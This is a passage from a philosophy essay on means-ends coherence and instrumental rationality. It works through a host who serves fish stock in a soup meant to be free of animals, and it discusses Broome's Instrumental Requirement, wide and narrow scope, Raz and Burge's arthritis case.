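# Means-ends coherence and conceptual error: can an agent that misunderstands its own concepts pursue its goals?

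## Ends, means and four ways a plan can fail

Means-ends coherence is a standard for rational action. Roughly, anyone who intends an end, and believes she must intend a certain step to reach it, should intend that step or revise the intention or the belief. The idea goes back to Kant's discussion of hypothetical imperatives and is part of the wider subject of instrumental rationality, the adoption of suitable means to one's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), virtually everyone considers instrumental rationality an important part of practical rationality, and some consider it the whole.

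An agent can meet the standard and still fail because of conceptual error, which is a failure to grasp how the concepts in one's own beliefs or plans are logically related. For example, she may intend to keep every animal out of a dish but not realise that a fish is an animal. An agent who makes such an error may defeat her plan by following it faithfully.

### Ends and means

An end, or goal, is what an agent intends to bring about. A means is something she does, chooses or intends in order to bring the end about. The tools and ingredients she uses are not themselves means. To believe something is to take it to be true. A concept is what an agent thinks with when she sorts things into kinds. Someone with the concept "animal" can think of a dog as an animal, and can wonder whether a sponge is one and get the answer wrong.

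Intention differs from wanting, since a person can want a cigarette all afternoon without ever intending to smoke it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes three forms. A cook may intend on Monday to make soup on Saturday. On Saturday she chops leeks with the further intention of making soup. She also chops them intentionally, not by accident. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On Monday the cook has decided to have soup, but not which soup or who will do the shopping. She fills in these details later, and each time she has to judge what would fit the plan so far, which she can get wrong if she misunderstands something.

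Means serve ends in several ways. Flicking a switch causes a room to be lit. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination wards off an illness that might interrupt the school year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes means that help to constitute their ends. Playing one bar of a sonata, for example, is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds the same contrast in Aristotle, between a drug that relieves pain and a thing whose existence already counts as "the partial or total realization of the end".

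Whether a means causes its end or constitutes it can depend on how one describes the end. If the end is a state, the room's being lit, then flicking the switch causes it. *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (Kelley 2022) describes a nearly ubiquitous view on which flicking the switch constitutes the action of illuminating the room, just as raising an arm constitutes voting. Kelley accepts many such cases but denies that every case is like this. For example, a person can sneeze by looking up at the sun, but looking up isn't part of the sneeze.

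Constitutive means depend on concepts more than other means do. One can learn whether a drug relieves pain by studying the drug and the pain, but learning whether a raised arm counts as a vote requires knowing what voting is in that room. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make for one. Williams counts this search for "constitutive solutions" as a form of deliberation, alongside the search for causes.

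Keeping animals out of a soup is also a constitutive means, because their absence is what the soup's being free of animals consists in. A flame, by contrast, causes the soup to be hot. A cook who misjudges what counts as an animal will think her soup turned out exactly as planned, whereas she would notice the cold soup that results from misjudging the flame.

### One soup, four hosts

A host intends to serve a soup with no animal in it but serves one made with fish stock. This failure has at least four possible explanations. Her guests would see the same failure in every case, but each explanation calls for a different remedy.

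Perhaps she mistook the fish stock for vegetable stock because the two tubs in the freezer had no labels. This misinformed host needs only information, and she will put the tub back once someone tells her what is in it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, thought that only mistakes of roughly this kind could make a desire or an action unreasonable, and even then he blamed the judgement. In the first kind he named, a passion rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not, like the vegetable stock the host thinks she is holding. In the second, a person chooses means that are insufficient for her end because she is wrong about causes and effects. In both cases, the desire or action stops as soon as the person recognises the mistake. Hume's example is a man who longs for a fruit he believes to be delicious, but stops longing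 for it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken.

An irresolute host knows what is in the tub and knows that she must leave it out if she is to serve a soup with no animal in it. She still intends to serve such a soup, but she does not intend to leave it out. It matters that she still has that end, because if she had dropped it, she would simply have changed her mind about dinner.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Hume overlooked people like the irresolute host. Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* reports her view that an agent who fails to respond to a reason she recognises shows "true irrationality", and that rage, grief or illness may explain the failure. Hume would have to say that the host does not really desire the animal-free soup, or that she desires something else more. Korsgaard uses such cases to defend the Kantian claim that reason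 alone can move people to act. Russell rejects this defence, but one can agree with him and still find the host recognisable. She already has the information she needs, so more of it would not help. She needs the resolve to leave the stock out or, failing that, she needs to admit that she has given up on the soup she meant to serve.

Suppose that the host is choosing among three soups and that her preferences run in a circle. She prefers lentil to mushroom, mushroom to leek, and leek to lentil. The lentil and mushroom soups use vegetable stock, but the leek soup uses fish stock, and she knows this. She starts cooking the lentil soup, then replaces it with the leek soup because she prefers it. Given another hour, she would swap the leek for mushroom and the mushroom for lentil, but the guests arrive while the leek soup is on the stove. She knows the relevant facts and acts promptly. To achieve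 her end, she needs a settled ranking with one of the two animal-free soups at the top.

Philosophers often use a "money pump" to show what is wrong with circular preferences. A trader charges the host a small fee for each swap until she has the soup she started with and less money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), many philosophers think that the pump only exposes the fault. That seems right, since her preferences are flawed even though nobody is likely to exploit them this way.

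The fourth host knows that the tub holds fish stock and that animals must stay out of the soup. She has already left out the bacon and refused a neighbour's chicken broth. But she does not count fish as animals, so she pours the stock in with a clear conscience. She has read the label, she does not lack resolve, and she ranks her soups consistently. To correct her mistake, she needs a better grasp of the concept "animal".

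The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action points out that behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. This helps to locate the fourth host's mistake. She intentionally adds fish stock, but she does not intentionally add anything that comes from an animal. The misinformed host does not even add fish stock intentionally, because she means to add vegetable stock.

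The misinformed host has only to learn what is in the tub, but the fourth host could learn the whole anatomy of the cod and still wonder whether a creature built like that is an animal. This is a reason to think that she is not just ignorant of a fact. Some would say that she is, because a guest could tell her that fish are animals, and she would then put the tub back as readily as the misinformed host would. On this view the two women differ only in the size of their mistake, since one is wrong about a tub and the other about all fish. The view is a serious one, partly because philosophers dispute whether any truth, including "fish are animals", holds simply because of the concepts in it.

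### Coherence and reasons

It would be odd to call the misinformed host irrational, even though she fails. In the best-known case of this kind, from Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams was torn over whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It is natural to say that he has no reason and only thinks he has. Yet if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain the act in the same way that reasons explain any other. Williams ruled that a desire gives an agent no reason for an act if the agent falsely believes that the act would serve it. He added that the man who drinks is still, "relative to his false belief, acting rationally".

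The case separates whether an act coheres with the agent's other attitudes from whether she has reason to do it. People often use "rational" for both. The answers can differ because of the agent's ends as well as the facts. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a madman intends to start a nuclear war, knows that intending to press a certain button will start it, and so intends to press it. His attitudes cohere, but anyone who thinks that reasons depend on what is valuable, whatever a person happens to desire, will deny that he ought to have these intentions.

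Coherence can also be local, holding among some of an agent's attitudes but not all of them. A smoker whose strongest desire is for health may still, out of habit, intend to have a cigarette and therefore intend to light it. His intention to light it fits his intention to smoke, but neither fits what he most wants. Similarly, each of the circling host's swaps fits the preference she acts on, but her preferences do not fit one another.

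Williams's verdict on the gin-and-petrol case applies equally to the misinformed host and the fourth host. Each falsely believes that the stock suits her end, so neither has a reason to pour it in, but each acts rationally given that belief. If conceptual error differs in kind from a mix-up over tubs, the gin-and-petrol case does not show the difference.

### Two kinds of irrationality

Philosophers now distinguish structural from substantive irrationality. An agent is structurally irrational when her attitudes conflict with one another, whatever the facts or her evidence. She is substantively irrational when she fails to respond to the reasons or evidence she has. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes, but she is substantively irrational because she makes the bet despite having strong reasons against it.

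A structural fault usually lies in a combination of attitudes, and one can spot it without deciding which of them is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he cannot sensibly keep the pair. One also needs to know little about the agent's situation. Whether a student should aim at medical school depends on her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, that combination is faulty whether or not she should aim at medical school, and it would be just as faulty with any other end and means.

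By these tests, the irresolute host and the circling host are structurally irrational. The misinformed host is neither structurally nor substantively irrational, as long as nothing in her evidence pointed to fish. If the lid was labelled "cod" and she ignored it, she failed to respond to evidence she had, which is a substantive fault.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, reject this division and reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. In Broome's example, Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she has no idea it is there, and nobody would call her irrational for eating. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on the state of a person's mind and is different from responding correctly to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires people to respond only to the reasons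 their evidence makes available, so Lois can eat the fish and be substantively rational as well. This reply seems sufficient, and the orthodox view in the theory of knowledge is already that people who ignore their evidence are irrational.

Other philosophers try to explain structural irrationality as a kind of substantive irrationality. On their account, attitudes clash when at least one of them is bound to lack the support of the agent's reasons, whatever her situation. Critics offer a counterexample. Suppose a woman's reasons allow her either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home, and her evidence shows that she must get on her bike if she is to go. She may intend to go, believe that she must get on her bike to do so, and yet have no intention of getting on it, since nothing obliges her to shop. Each of these is reasonable on its own, but together they are incoherent. One of the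 defenders' replies is that forming the intention to go changes what she has reason to do. Still, the example gives some ground for distinguishing structural from substantive irrationality.

The fourth host does not fit easily under either heading. With letters in place of her concepts, she intends a soup with no A in it, believes that F is not A, and adds F, which is a consistent pattern. A critic may object that "fish" implies "animal", so her own beliefs commit her to there being an animal in the soup. Some philosophers hold that it is irrational not to believe what one's beliefs entail, but others find this too harsh, at least when only a complex proof would reveal the entailment.

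Whether the substantive charge holds depends on her history. If she sat through years of biology lessons, she is like a baseball fan who overrates the evidence that his team will win today. He sees no conflict among his beliefs, but he has still failed to respond properly to his evidence. If everyone she grew up with spoke of "animals and fish" as two separate things, even that charge is hard to justify.

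So it remains open whether she is irrational or merely wrong, and if irrational, in what way. How far an agent like her can succeed is a separate question. If the freezer had held only vegetable stock that evening, she would have served the soup she intended while still misunderstanding what an animal is.

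## What means-ends coherence requires, and why

Means-ends coherence concerns the steps that an agent believes she must *intend* if she is to reach her end. Philosophers arrived at this wording after finding that simpler versions implied that some people were irrational when they were not.

### Which means, and when

Means-ends coherence requires an agent to intend the means she believes are necessary for her end, those without which she won't reach it. It doesn't require her to intend every means she believes would be enough. Suppose a man intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there, but he intends to take the boat instead because it is cheaper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he isn't obviously incoherent. Brunero gives a similar example in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, where a donor knows that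 she can give money to a charity by posting a cheque or by dropping cash in a box. If she had to intend every sufficient means, she would be at fault for posting the cheque without also dropping off the cash.

That is still too broad. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since it will occur whether or not she intends it, but she does need to intend to use her instruments, because she won't use them otherwise. In John Broome's example, a traveller must wake at six to catch a flight to Venice, but he need not intend to wake then because he knows that the neighbour's donkey will wake him.

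The requirement depends on whether the agent believes that *intending* the means is necessary. Limiting it to actions would exclude the donkey case, since waking up isn't something a person does, but Broome has a counterexample, adapted from Frances Kamm and quoted by Núñez (2020) in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine and believes that the dose will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit someone new, and believes that she can free a bed only by killing a patient. Killing is an action, and she believes it is necessary for the admission, but she need not intend it, because she believes she will do it anyway. Núñez knows of nobody who finds irrationality in cases like these.

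An agent is means-ends incoherent only if she also believes that she needs to intend the means now. A student who has just begun a doctorate knows that one day she will have to intend to hand in the final paperwork, but she can form that intention later if she trusts herself to do so in time. Joseph Raz concluded that this kind of incoherence may be very rare. It can arise when time is running out, as when a swimmer intends to race tomorrow and the online registration is about to close. Even then, Brunero would allow a short grace period, because people need a little time to bring their intentions into line.

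A last difficulty is that people believe many things without being certain of them. A man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bike. Some would say he can still rationally intend to arrive on time. Others answer that he can aim to do so but can't rationally intend it. The second answer better fits Bratman's idea that intentions are parts of plans. If the man intended to be there at nine, he could arrange to speak then, and he plainly shouldn't.

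### Broome's formula

Broome's Instrumental Requirement, which Núñez gives in its 2013 form, takes in most of these refinements. In slightly different words, rationality requires of an agent that if, at a given time,

1. she intends that *e*, and
2. she believes that *e* would fail to come about if *m* did, and would fail for that reason, and
3. she believes that *m* would fail to come about if she herself did not intend it at that time, and would fail for that reason,

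then at that time she intends that *m*.

The letters stand for states of affairs. For the irresolute host, *e* is that the soup has no animal in it, and *m* is that the fish stock stays out of the pot. She intends *e*. She believes that *e* depends on *m*, and that *m* depends on her intending it, since nobody else is in the kitchen. She does not intend *m*, so she violates the requirement. Suppose instead that her husband has promised to pour the stock down the sink at six o'clock, whatever she decides. Then the third clause is false of her, and she can remain undecided about the stock without being incoherent.

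The second clause connects the means to the end, and the third connects the means to the agent's will. The third clause must also concern the agent as herself. Suppose a cook reads on a rota that the person on duty must turn off the gas, but has forgotten that she is that person. She believes, of someone who is in fact her, that the gas will stay on unless that person intends to turn it off. She isn't incoherent if she goes home without intending to turn it off. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, marks this point in an earlier version of the formula by putting an asterisk on "she".

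That earlier version uses "only if" where the later one uses "because of that". It doesn't mention *m* as a means to *e*, and Broome thought this omission made it slightly more general. The later wording restores the idea that the end depends on the means. Neither version concerns how strongly the agent wants the end or whether the end is good.

### Wide and narrow scope

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Let I(*e*) stand for his intending the end, B for his belief that he will reach it only if he intends the means, and I(*m*) for his intending the means. Let R stand for "rationality requires that". There are two ways to state what rationality requires of him:

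- Narrow scope: (I(*e*) ∧ B) → R(I(*m*))
- Wide scope: R((I(*e*) ∧ B) → I(*m*))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". On the narrow reading, once the ruler intends to stay in power and has the belief, rationality requires him to intend the killing. On the wide reading, which Broome's formula expresses, rationality requires him not to have that intention and belief without also intending to kill. He can meet this requirement by intending to kill, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising his belief.

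The choice between the two readings matters to anyone who thinks that people ought to be as rationality requires. For them, the narrow reading implies that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival merely because he intends to keep power and has formed a view about how to do so. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In Stephen Darwall's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and thinks that this calls for a cleaver. Surely this doesn't give her a strong reason to use one. The wide reading implies only that the ruler ought to do one of three things, and he can choose the decent one.

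This defence depends on the fact that "rationality requires that *q*" does not follow from "rationality requires that if *p* then *q*" together with *p*. Broome compares this to necessity. Necessarily, if Anna is a widow, she has been married. But if Anna is a widow, it does not follow that her marriage was necessary, because she could have stayed single.

Raz thinks the unwelcome conclusion does follow, at least for reasons. If the ruler has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination, he has a reason to do anything that would get him out of it, including intending to kill. Broome replies that you have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could do so either by eating the meal on the table or by killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. Raz and Mark Schroeder answer that you do have such a reason, but that other reasons outweigh it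 so heavily that mentioning it sounds absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, this answer would serve the other side equally well, because if it is harmless to admit a hopelessly outweighed reason for suicide, it is also harmless to admit one for killing the rival.

A ruler who can drop neither his intention nor his belief can avoid the combination only by intending to kill. If people ought to take any necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill, and the bootstrapping problem returns. One response is to reject this principle, which has a well-known counterexample. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission, but if he accepts he will almost certainly never write a word. It seems that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that someone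 who ought to write the review and also ought to decline the commission can't do everything he ought to do.

The wide reading faces a different objection, based on symmetry. It treats the three ways of escaping incoherence alike, but they don't seem alike. The irresolute host could decide to leave out the stock. She could give up on making an animal-free soup, though that looks more like avoiding the requirement than meeting it. Or she could talk herself out of believing that the stock has to stay out, which looks like self-deception.

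A defender of wide scope can reply that the requirement only identifies a faulty combination, and that other standards settle which part of it to change. If the host drops a well-supported belief because it is inconvenient, she becomes coherent but stops responding to her evidence, which is a substantive fault. The reply seems right, since everybody needs a standard for giving up beliefs. Jonathan Way, Brunero and Sam Shpall have each answered objections of this kind. Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, sets out a related difficulty that Brunero sees for people who think we always ought to be coherent. If we ought to be coherent, and if that gives us some reason to do anything that would make us coherent, then we have a reason to abandon a means-end belief even when all our evidence supports it. That reason would be strange, since it would rest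 on neither evidence nor any benefit. But the strangeness comes from the further claim that coherence always supplies reasons, which one can reject while accepting the wide reading.

### Desires, other means and actions

Some philosophers find the requirement too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood think an account of instrumental rationality should cover desires as well as intentions, and should also cover means that the agent does not believe are necessary. The second point has some merit, because people mostly choose among means none of which is necessary. Broome himself accepts a further requirement to intend whatever one believes is the best means to an intended end.

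It is more doubtful that means-ends coherence applies to desires. Harcourt (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, criticises the strategy of turning a Humean theory of how desires explain actions into a theory of instrumental rationality, because the norms would then apply to desires as such. But someone who wants a cigarette all afternoon and has decided not to smoke is not irrational for failing to look for matches.

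Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* instead treats instrumental rationality as relating one intentional action to another, as when someone writes a chapter because she is writing a book. He holds that someone who pursues an end must take at least one means that would be enough to reach it, and is irrational if she knows she is taking none. The doner who posts a cheque meets this requirement, because she needs to take only one of the routes she knows.

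Brunero thinks that Tenenbaum's starting point leaves out clear cases. The swimmer intends to race tomorrow, knows that she must register, and lets registration close without intending to register. She is irrational, but she has not yet begun to do anything about the race. Tenenbaum can reply that actions have gaps. Someone baking a cake is still baking it while she checks on the cat, so perhaps the swimmer's action begins with a gap, at the moment she decides. Brunero answers that a gap needs something on either side. If the swimmer never takes a step towards the race, there is no larger action for the gap to belong to. He suggests that Tenenbaum add intentions about the future to the theory's starting points, since the theory would give up little by including them.

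Brunero's objection about sufficient means is more fundamental. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead, she lobbies committees and writes a careful proposal, though she isn't sure either will succeed. She passes up the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she seems perfectly rational. Tenenbaum would say that Patty should change her end to *trying* to hire a logician, for which lobbying is sufficient.

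Brunero doubts that Patty's end is only to try to get a logician. She would say that she is after a logician, and if she gets one, it will be natural to say that she was getting one all along. Treating her end as trying also hides conflicts between her ends. As chair, she automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire, so she can't both get a hire and stay off the committee, though she can *try* to get a hire and stay off it. It also counts too many people as rational. Suppose that the mathematics department has offered Patty a post and she need only walk over and collect the paperwork, but she has an intense phobia of the mathematics building, so she lobbies the dean's committee instead. If unwillingness is enough to change her end from getting a hire to trying to get one, she is as rational as her counterpart who refuses on principle. Telling the two apart requires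 asking whether they have good reasons for refusing, which is not a question about coherence. A requirement about necessary means avoids that question, which is a good reason to keep it as the central case.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, wants to narrow the subject by distinguishing reasoning about means from reasoning about what an end consists in. Suppose someone who means to respect a friend's privacy decides to knock before entering her room. On Sylvan's view, she knocks because that is what respecting her friend's privacy consists in on this occasion, not as a means of bringing about a state of affairs in which that privacy is respected. By this standard, much of the host's reasoning isn't instrumental either, because leaving animals out is part of what a soup with no animal in it consists in. Sylvan may be right about the word "instrumental", but Broome's formula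 still applies in both cases. Its second clause requires only a belief that the end depends on the means, and an end can depend on its parts as much as on its causes.

### Why incoherence is a fault

Nearly everyone agrees that the irresolute host has gone wrong. Explaining why is harder, because her end may not be worth pursuing, and merely having it gives her no reason to pursue it. Broome points out that requirements come from many sources. Convention, for example, requires people to shake hands with the right hand. Someone who offers the left has broken the convention, but that doesn't settle whether she had any reason to follow it. Broome likewise leaves open whether people have any reason to do what rationality requires.

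An explanation must account for why incoherent people go wrong whatever their ends, and why people who escape incoherence get something right, however they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses the second point. Its example is a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes she must intend to poison the office coffee to do so. She knows she should give up the whole idea, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. This is appalling, but her attitudes now fit together in a way they did not before.

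Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, among others, argue that means-ends incoherence is a fault because an agent's reasons always fail to support at least one of the clashing attitudes. The standard objection is the case of a woman who is free to go to the supermarket or stay at home. Kiesewetter replies that an intention one will not carry out tends to waste resources. If the woman keeps her intention to shop but never intends to get on her bike, she may put off cooking lunch to wait for groceries she will not buy. This is a plausible reason against keeping the intention, but it does not explain why the poisoner still got something right when she moved further from what her reasons support.

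Lee describes an account from Brunero's 2020 book that doesn't appeal to reasons. On this account, belief aims at truth and intention aims at controlled action, roughly as a liver has the function of filtering blood. Suppose someone intends an end, believes that she will reach it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. If her belief is true, she won't reach the end, so her intention fails. If she does reach the end, her belief was false. Either way, at least one of her attitudes misses its aim, and we can know this without knowing anything else about her. The poisoner has removed that guarantee of failure, which is what she got right. On Brunero's view, missing such an aim is not a failure to respond to reasons, and the pressure people feel when someone points out their incoherence comes from the nature of intention.

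Lee objects that calling an incoherent person irrational is a criticism, and she may ask what justifies it. If she has no reason to be coherent, she can apparently ignore the criticism. Lee's justification is that she breaks a valid rule of reasoning. Suppose a man reasons, "I shall visit Venice. Buying a ticket is necessary for this. So I shall buy a ticket." The rule he follows is valid because he can't carry out his intention to visit Venice without carrying out his intention to buy a ticket. Lee argues that if he has good grounds for the premises, he has a reason to form the intention to buy a ticket.

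Brunero describes a case in which incoherence benefits the agent. Professor Henri Liable never follows through on his duties, and his head of department, who is good at reading people, has started giving them to others. Henri plans to certify a new course and knows that he must contact the administrators to do it, but he does not intend to contact them. His sincere plan earns him goodwill, and his failure to act on it spares him future work. Lee replies that such benefits do not affect the rule's validity, and that Henri could hardly cite them to the head of department. That is true, but it shows only that Henri is open to criticism, which Brunero accepts. It remains in dispute whether Henri has more reason to become coherent than to stay as he is, and the case still seems to be a problem for the view that people always ought to be coherent.

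Gilbert Harman and Kieran Setiya think the fault lies in the agent's beliefs. On their view, a person who intends to do something believes she will do it. So the irresolute host believes she will serve an animal-free soup, and she also believes she will serve it only if she intends to leave out the stock. These beliefs imply that she intends to leave it out, so she must either believe that she does or give up one of them. If she believes it, she is wrong about her own mind, and Setiya argues that this kind of mistake is irrational. The main objection is that people can intend things without believing they will do them. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that, once on his bicycle, he tends to ride on absent-mindedly. He can still be incoherent about the means of getting there.

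R. Jay Wallace weakened the account to meet such cases. He held that someone who intends an end need only believe that it is possible. An incoherent person then has three inconsistent beliefs: that the end is possible, that it is possible only if she intends the means, and that she doesn't intend the means. In *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, Brunero (2005) responds with the example of Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she must study, but doesn't intend to study and hasn't noticed this. She has no belief about the missing intention, so her beliefs are consistent, yet she is incoherent. Wallace can reply that failing to notice is irrational in these circumstances. Even so, a person could make her beliefs consistent by wrongly coming to think that she intends to study, without forming the intention she needs.

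Bratman argues that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern our own lives, and someone who intends an end but not the means she thinks necessary fails to govern herself on that occasion. People who can't change an end can't govern themselves in that respect, so on his view this reason lapses and doesn't give them a reason to take terrible means. Brunero objects with a case that Lee retells. A man intends to smoke, and someone stands ready to thwart him if he ever decides to stop. He never decides to stop, so nobody interferes. He can't change his end, but he seems to govern himself as well as any other smoker. Bratman then has to allow that the man has a reason to be coherent, which threatens to give him a reason to intend to buy cigarettes merely because he can't give up his intention to smoke them.

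Niko Kolodny holds that the requirement only appears to have authority. An incoherent person can usually see that something in her attitudes has to change, and on reflection she will reach a view about what. A friend who tells her that rationality requires a change is in effect reminding her of what she already thinks her reasons support. She may be mistaken about those reasons, in which case it isn't true that she ought to do what she feels she ought to do. The account fits ordinary cases of advice well, but it has trouble with the poisoner, who goes against her own view of her reasons when she forms the intention to poison the coffee. If coherence consisted only in following that view, she would have got nothing right.

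Alex Worsnip's definition of incoherence starts from how hard it is to imagine someone calmly holding incoherent attitudes while fully aware of them. As Way (2022) explains in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, attitudes are incoherent on this definition when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them is disposed to revise at least one of them once she is conscious of them all together. Alice's attitudes fit the definition, because we expect her to open a book or give up on the test as soon as she notices the gap in her plan.

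Way objects that the definition is too broad. Someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, would tend to believe *q* if she brought both beliefs to mind. So the definition seems to count her as incoherent if she doesn't believe *q*, even when she isn't thinking about the matter. Many philosophers, following Harman, deny that coherence requires people to clutter their minds with such consequences. The dispute bears on anyone who overlooks what her own concepts imply.

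Worsnip adds that coherence gives people reasons to rule out incoherent options when they deliberate. Someone deciding whether to attend a conference in Auckland, which she can only reach by flying, doesn't seriously consider attending without flying, and on Worsnip's view she is right to rule this out because it would be incoherent. Way suggests the simpler explanation that she can't get there without flying. He also doubts that one can criticise a person for falling short of a standard while granting that she has no reason to care about it, since a eulogy, for example, is no worse for being unfunny.

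### Raz's myth

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, questions whether means-ends coherence involves a special kind of rationality. He begins with two thoughts that are in tension. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim by making the killing his goal. Yet a person with evil ends who fails to take the means to them seems irrational in just the same way as a person with worthy ends who fails to take the means to theirs.

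Raz holds that reasons to take a means come from the value of what the means helps to bring about, whether or not anyone has adopted that as an end. For example, Annabel cares only about her career and has never made it her end to feed her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would be absurd to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. More generally, Raz thinks that if we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow one or another of the available plans for doing it.

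Someone who fails to take the means to her ends still shows a fault, but Raz denies that the fault is peculiar to means. In his example, a teacher who believes he ought to care about how well he teaches, but doesn't, is weak in adopting ends. If he does care but can't bring himself to write the detailed comments he believes good teaching requires, he is weak in taking means. The weakness is the same in both cases, but philosophers call only the second a failure of instrumental rationality, which Raz doesn't consider a distinct form of rationality. Incoherence shows that an agent's rational capacities are working badly, much as misjudging a distance shows that her eyesight is poor. We have reason to be agents whose capacities work well, because such agents achieve more of what is worth achieving, but it doesn't follow that the murderer has any reason to be efficient on this occasion.

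Raz claims less than the word "myth" suggests. Broome notes that Raz accepts something like the Instrumental Requirement, and he agrees with Raz that a reason to be a rational agent need not yield a reason to satisfy the requirement each time. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, likewise reads Raz as keeping both reasons to facilitate worthwhile ends and certain virtues of agency, and denying only that there is anything distinctively instrumental about rationality. The main objection is that incoherence seems to call for a response in a way that poor eyesight doesn't. Someone who learns that she is incoherent feels that she should change her mind immediately. Raz's account explains why her incoherence is a defect better than it explains why she feels this. According to Sylvan, Raz's doubts turned out to be special cases of a wider doubt about whether people have reason to be coherent in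 any respect. If so, means and ends present no special problem, and the irresolute host is in the same position as someone with contradictory beliefs.

### The means-end belief as the agent holds it

These disputes are about why the requirement matters, but what it applies to is clearer. All of Broome's clauses are about what the agent intends and believes, whether or not her beliefs are true. Broome remarks that someone may intend an end, fail to take what is in fact the means to it, and be entirely rational, because she might not believe that it is the means and might have no evidence that it is.

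The fourth host, who doesn't count fish as animals, easily meets the requirement. She intends to make a soup with no animal in it. She believes that this depends on keeping out the bacon and the chicken broth, and that they will stay out only if she intends it. All three clauses are therefore true of her for those means, and she intends to keep both out, as required. For the fish stock, the first clause is still true of her but the second is not. She doesn't believe that an animal-free soup depends on keeping the stock out, so she isn't required to intend to keep it out. Wide and narrow scope give the same result here, because the conditions in both versions include a belief she lacks.

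She also meets the requirement under a broader description. She believes that she must intend to keep every animal out. Although fish are animals, she does intend to keep every animal out, which is why she turned down the broth.

Perhaps her fault is instead that her intentions conflict, since she intends that the soup contain no animal and that it contain fish stock. But the usual norm against conflicting intentions also depends on the agent's beliefs, because it prohibits intending two ends that one *believes* to be inconsistent. Núñez proposes a weaker norm still, because of a case from Bratman. A player has to hit either of two targets to win a video game, and knows that hitting one will end the game before she can hit the other. She shoots at both, which improves her chances, and many philosophers think that she can rationally intend to hit each. On Núñez's version, she would be irrational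 only if she believed that *intending* to hit one target would stop her hitting the other. The host satisfies both norms, because she sees no conflict between keeping animals out of the soup and using fish stock.

Brunero does think that a person can have all the right intentions and still reason badly about means. A man intends to buy a boat, believes that he must borrow money to do so, and intends to borrow it. He sees no reason to borrow, perhaps because it would put him too far into debt, but he never concludes that he has no reason to buy the boat. Brunero counts this failure as a form of instrumental irrationality, even though the man's intentions are consistent. The fourth host also misses a connection, but she has never accepted the premise she needs, that fish are animals. The man already believes that he must borrow to buy the boat, and only has to put two of his thoughts together.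 The host also differs from Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who grants the premises of an argument but refuses to draw its conclusion.

If a guest persuades her of it while she is still holding the tub, she will believe that making the soup she intends depends on leaving out the stock, and that leaving it out is up to her. As long as she believes this, she must either intend to leave out the stock or give up her intention to make animal-free soup. If she does neither, she becomes incoherent in the same way as the irresolute host.

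## What it is to misunderstand a concept

The fourth host is means-ends coherent, yet she pours fish stock into a soup meant to contain no animals. This description assumes that she had that end. But she has never counted fish as animals, so her end may have been a soup with no land creatures or birds in it. In that case she got the soup she intended, and there is no failure to explain. To say that she failed, one has to show that she has the ordinary concept "animal" and misunderstands it.

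### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) gives the best-known example of someone thinking with a concept he misunderstands. A patient has had arthritis for years and correctly believes that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

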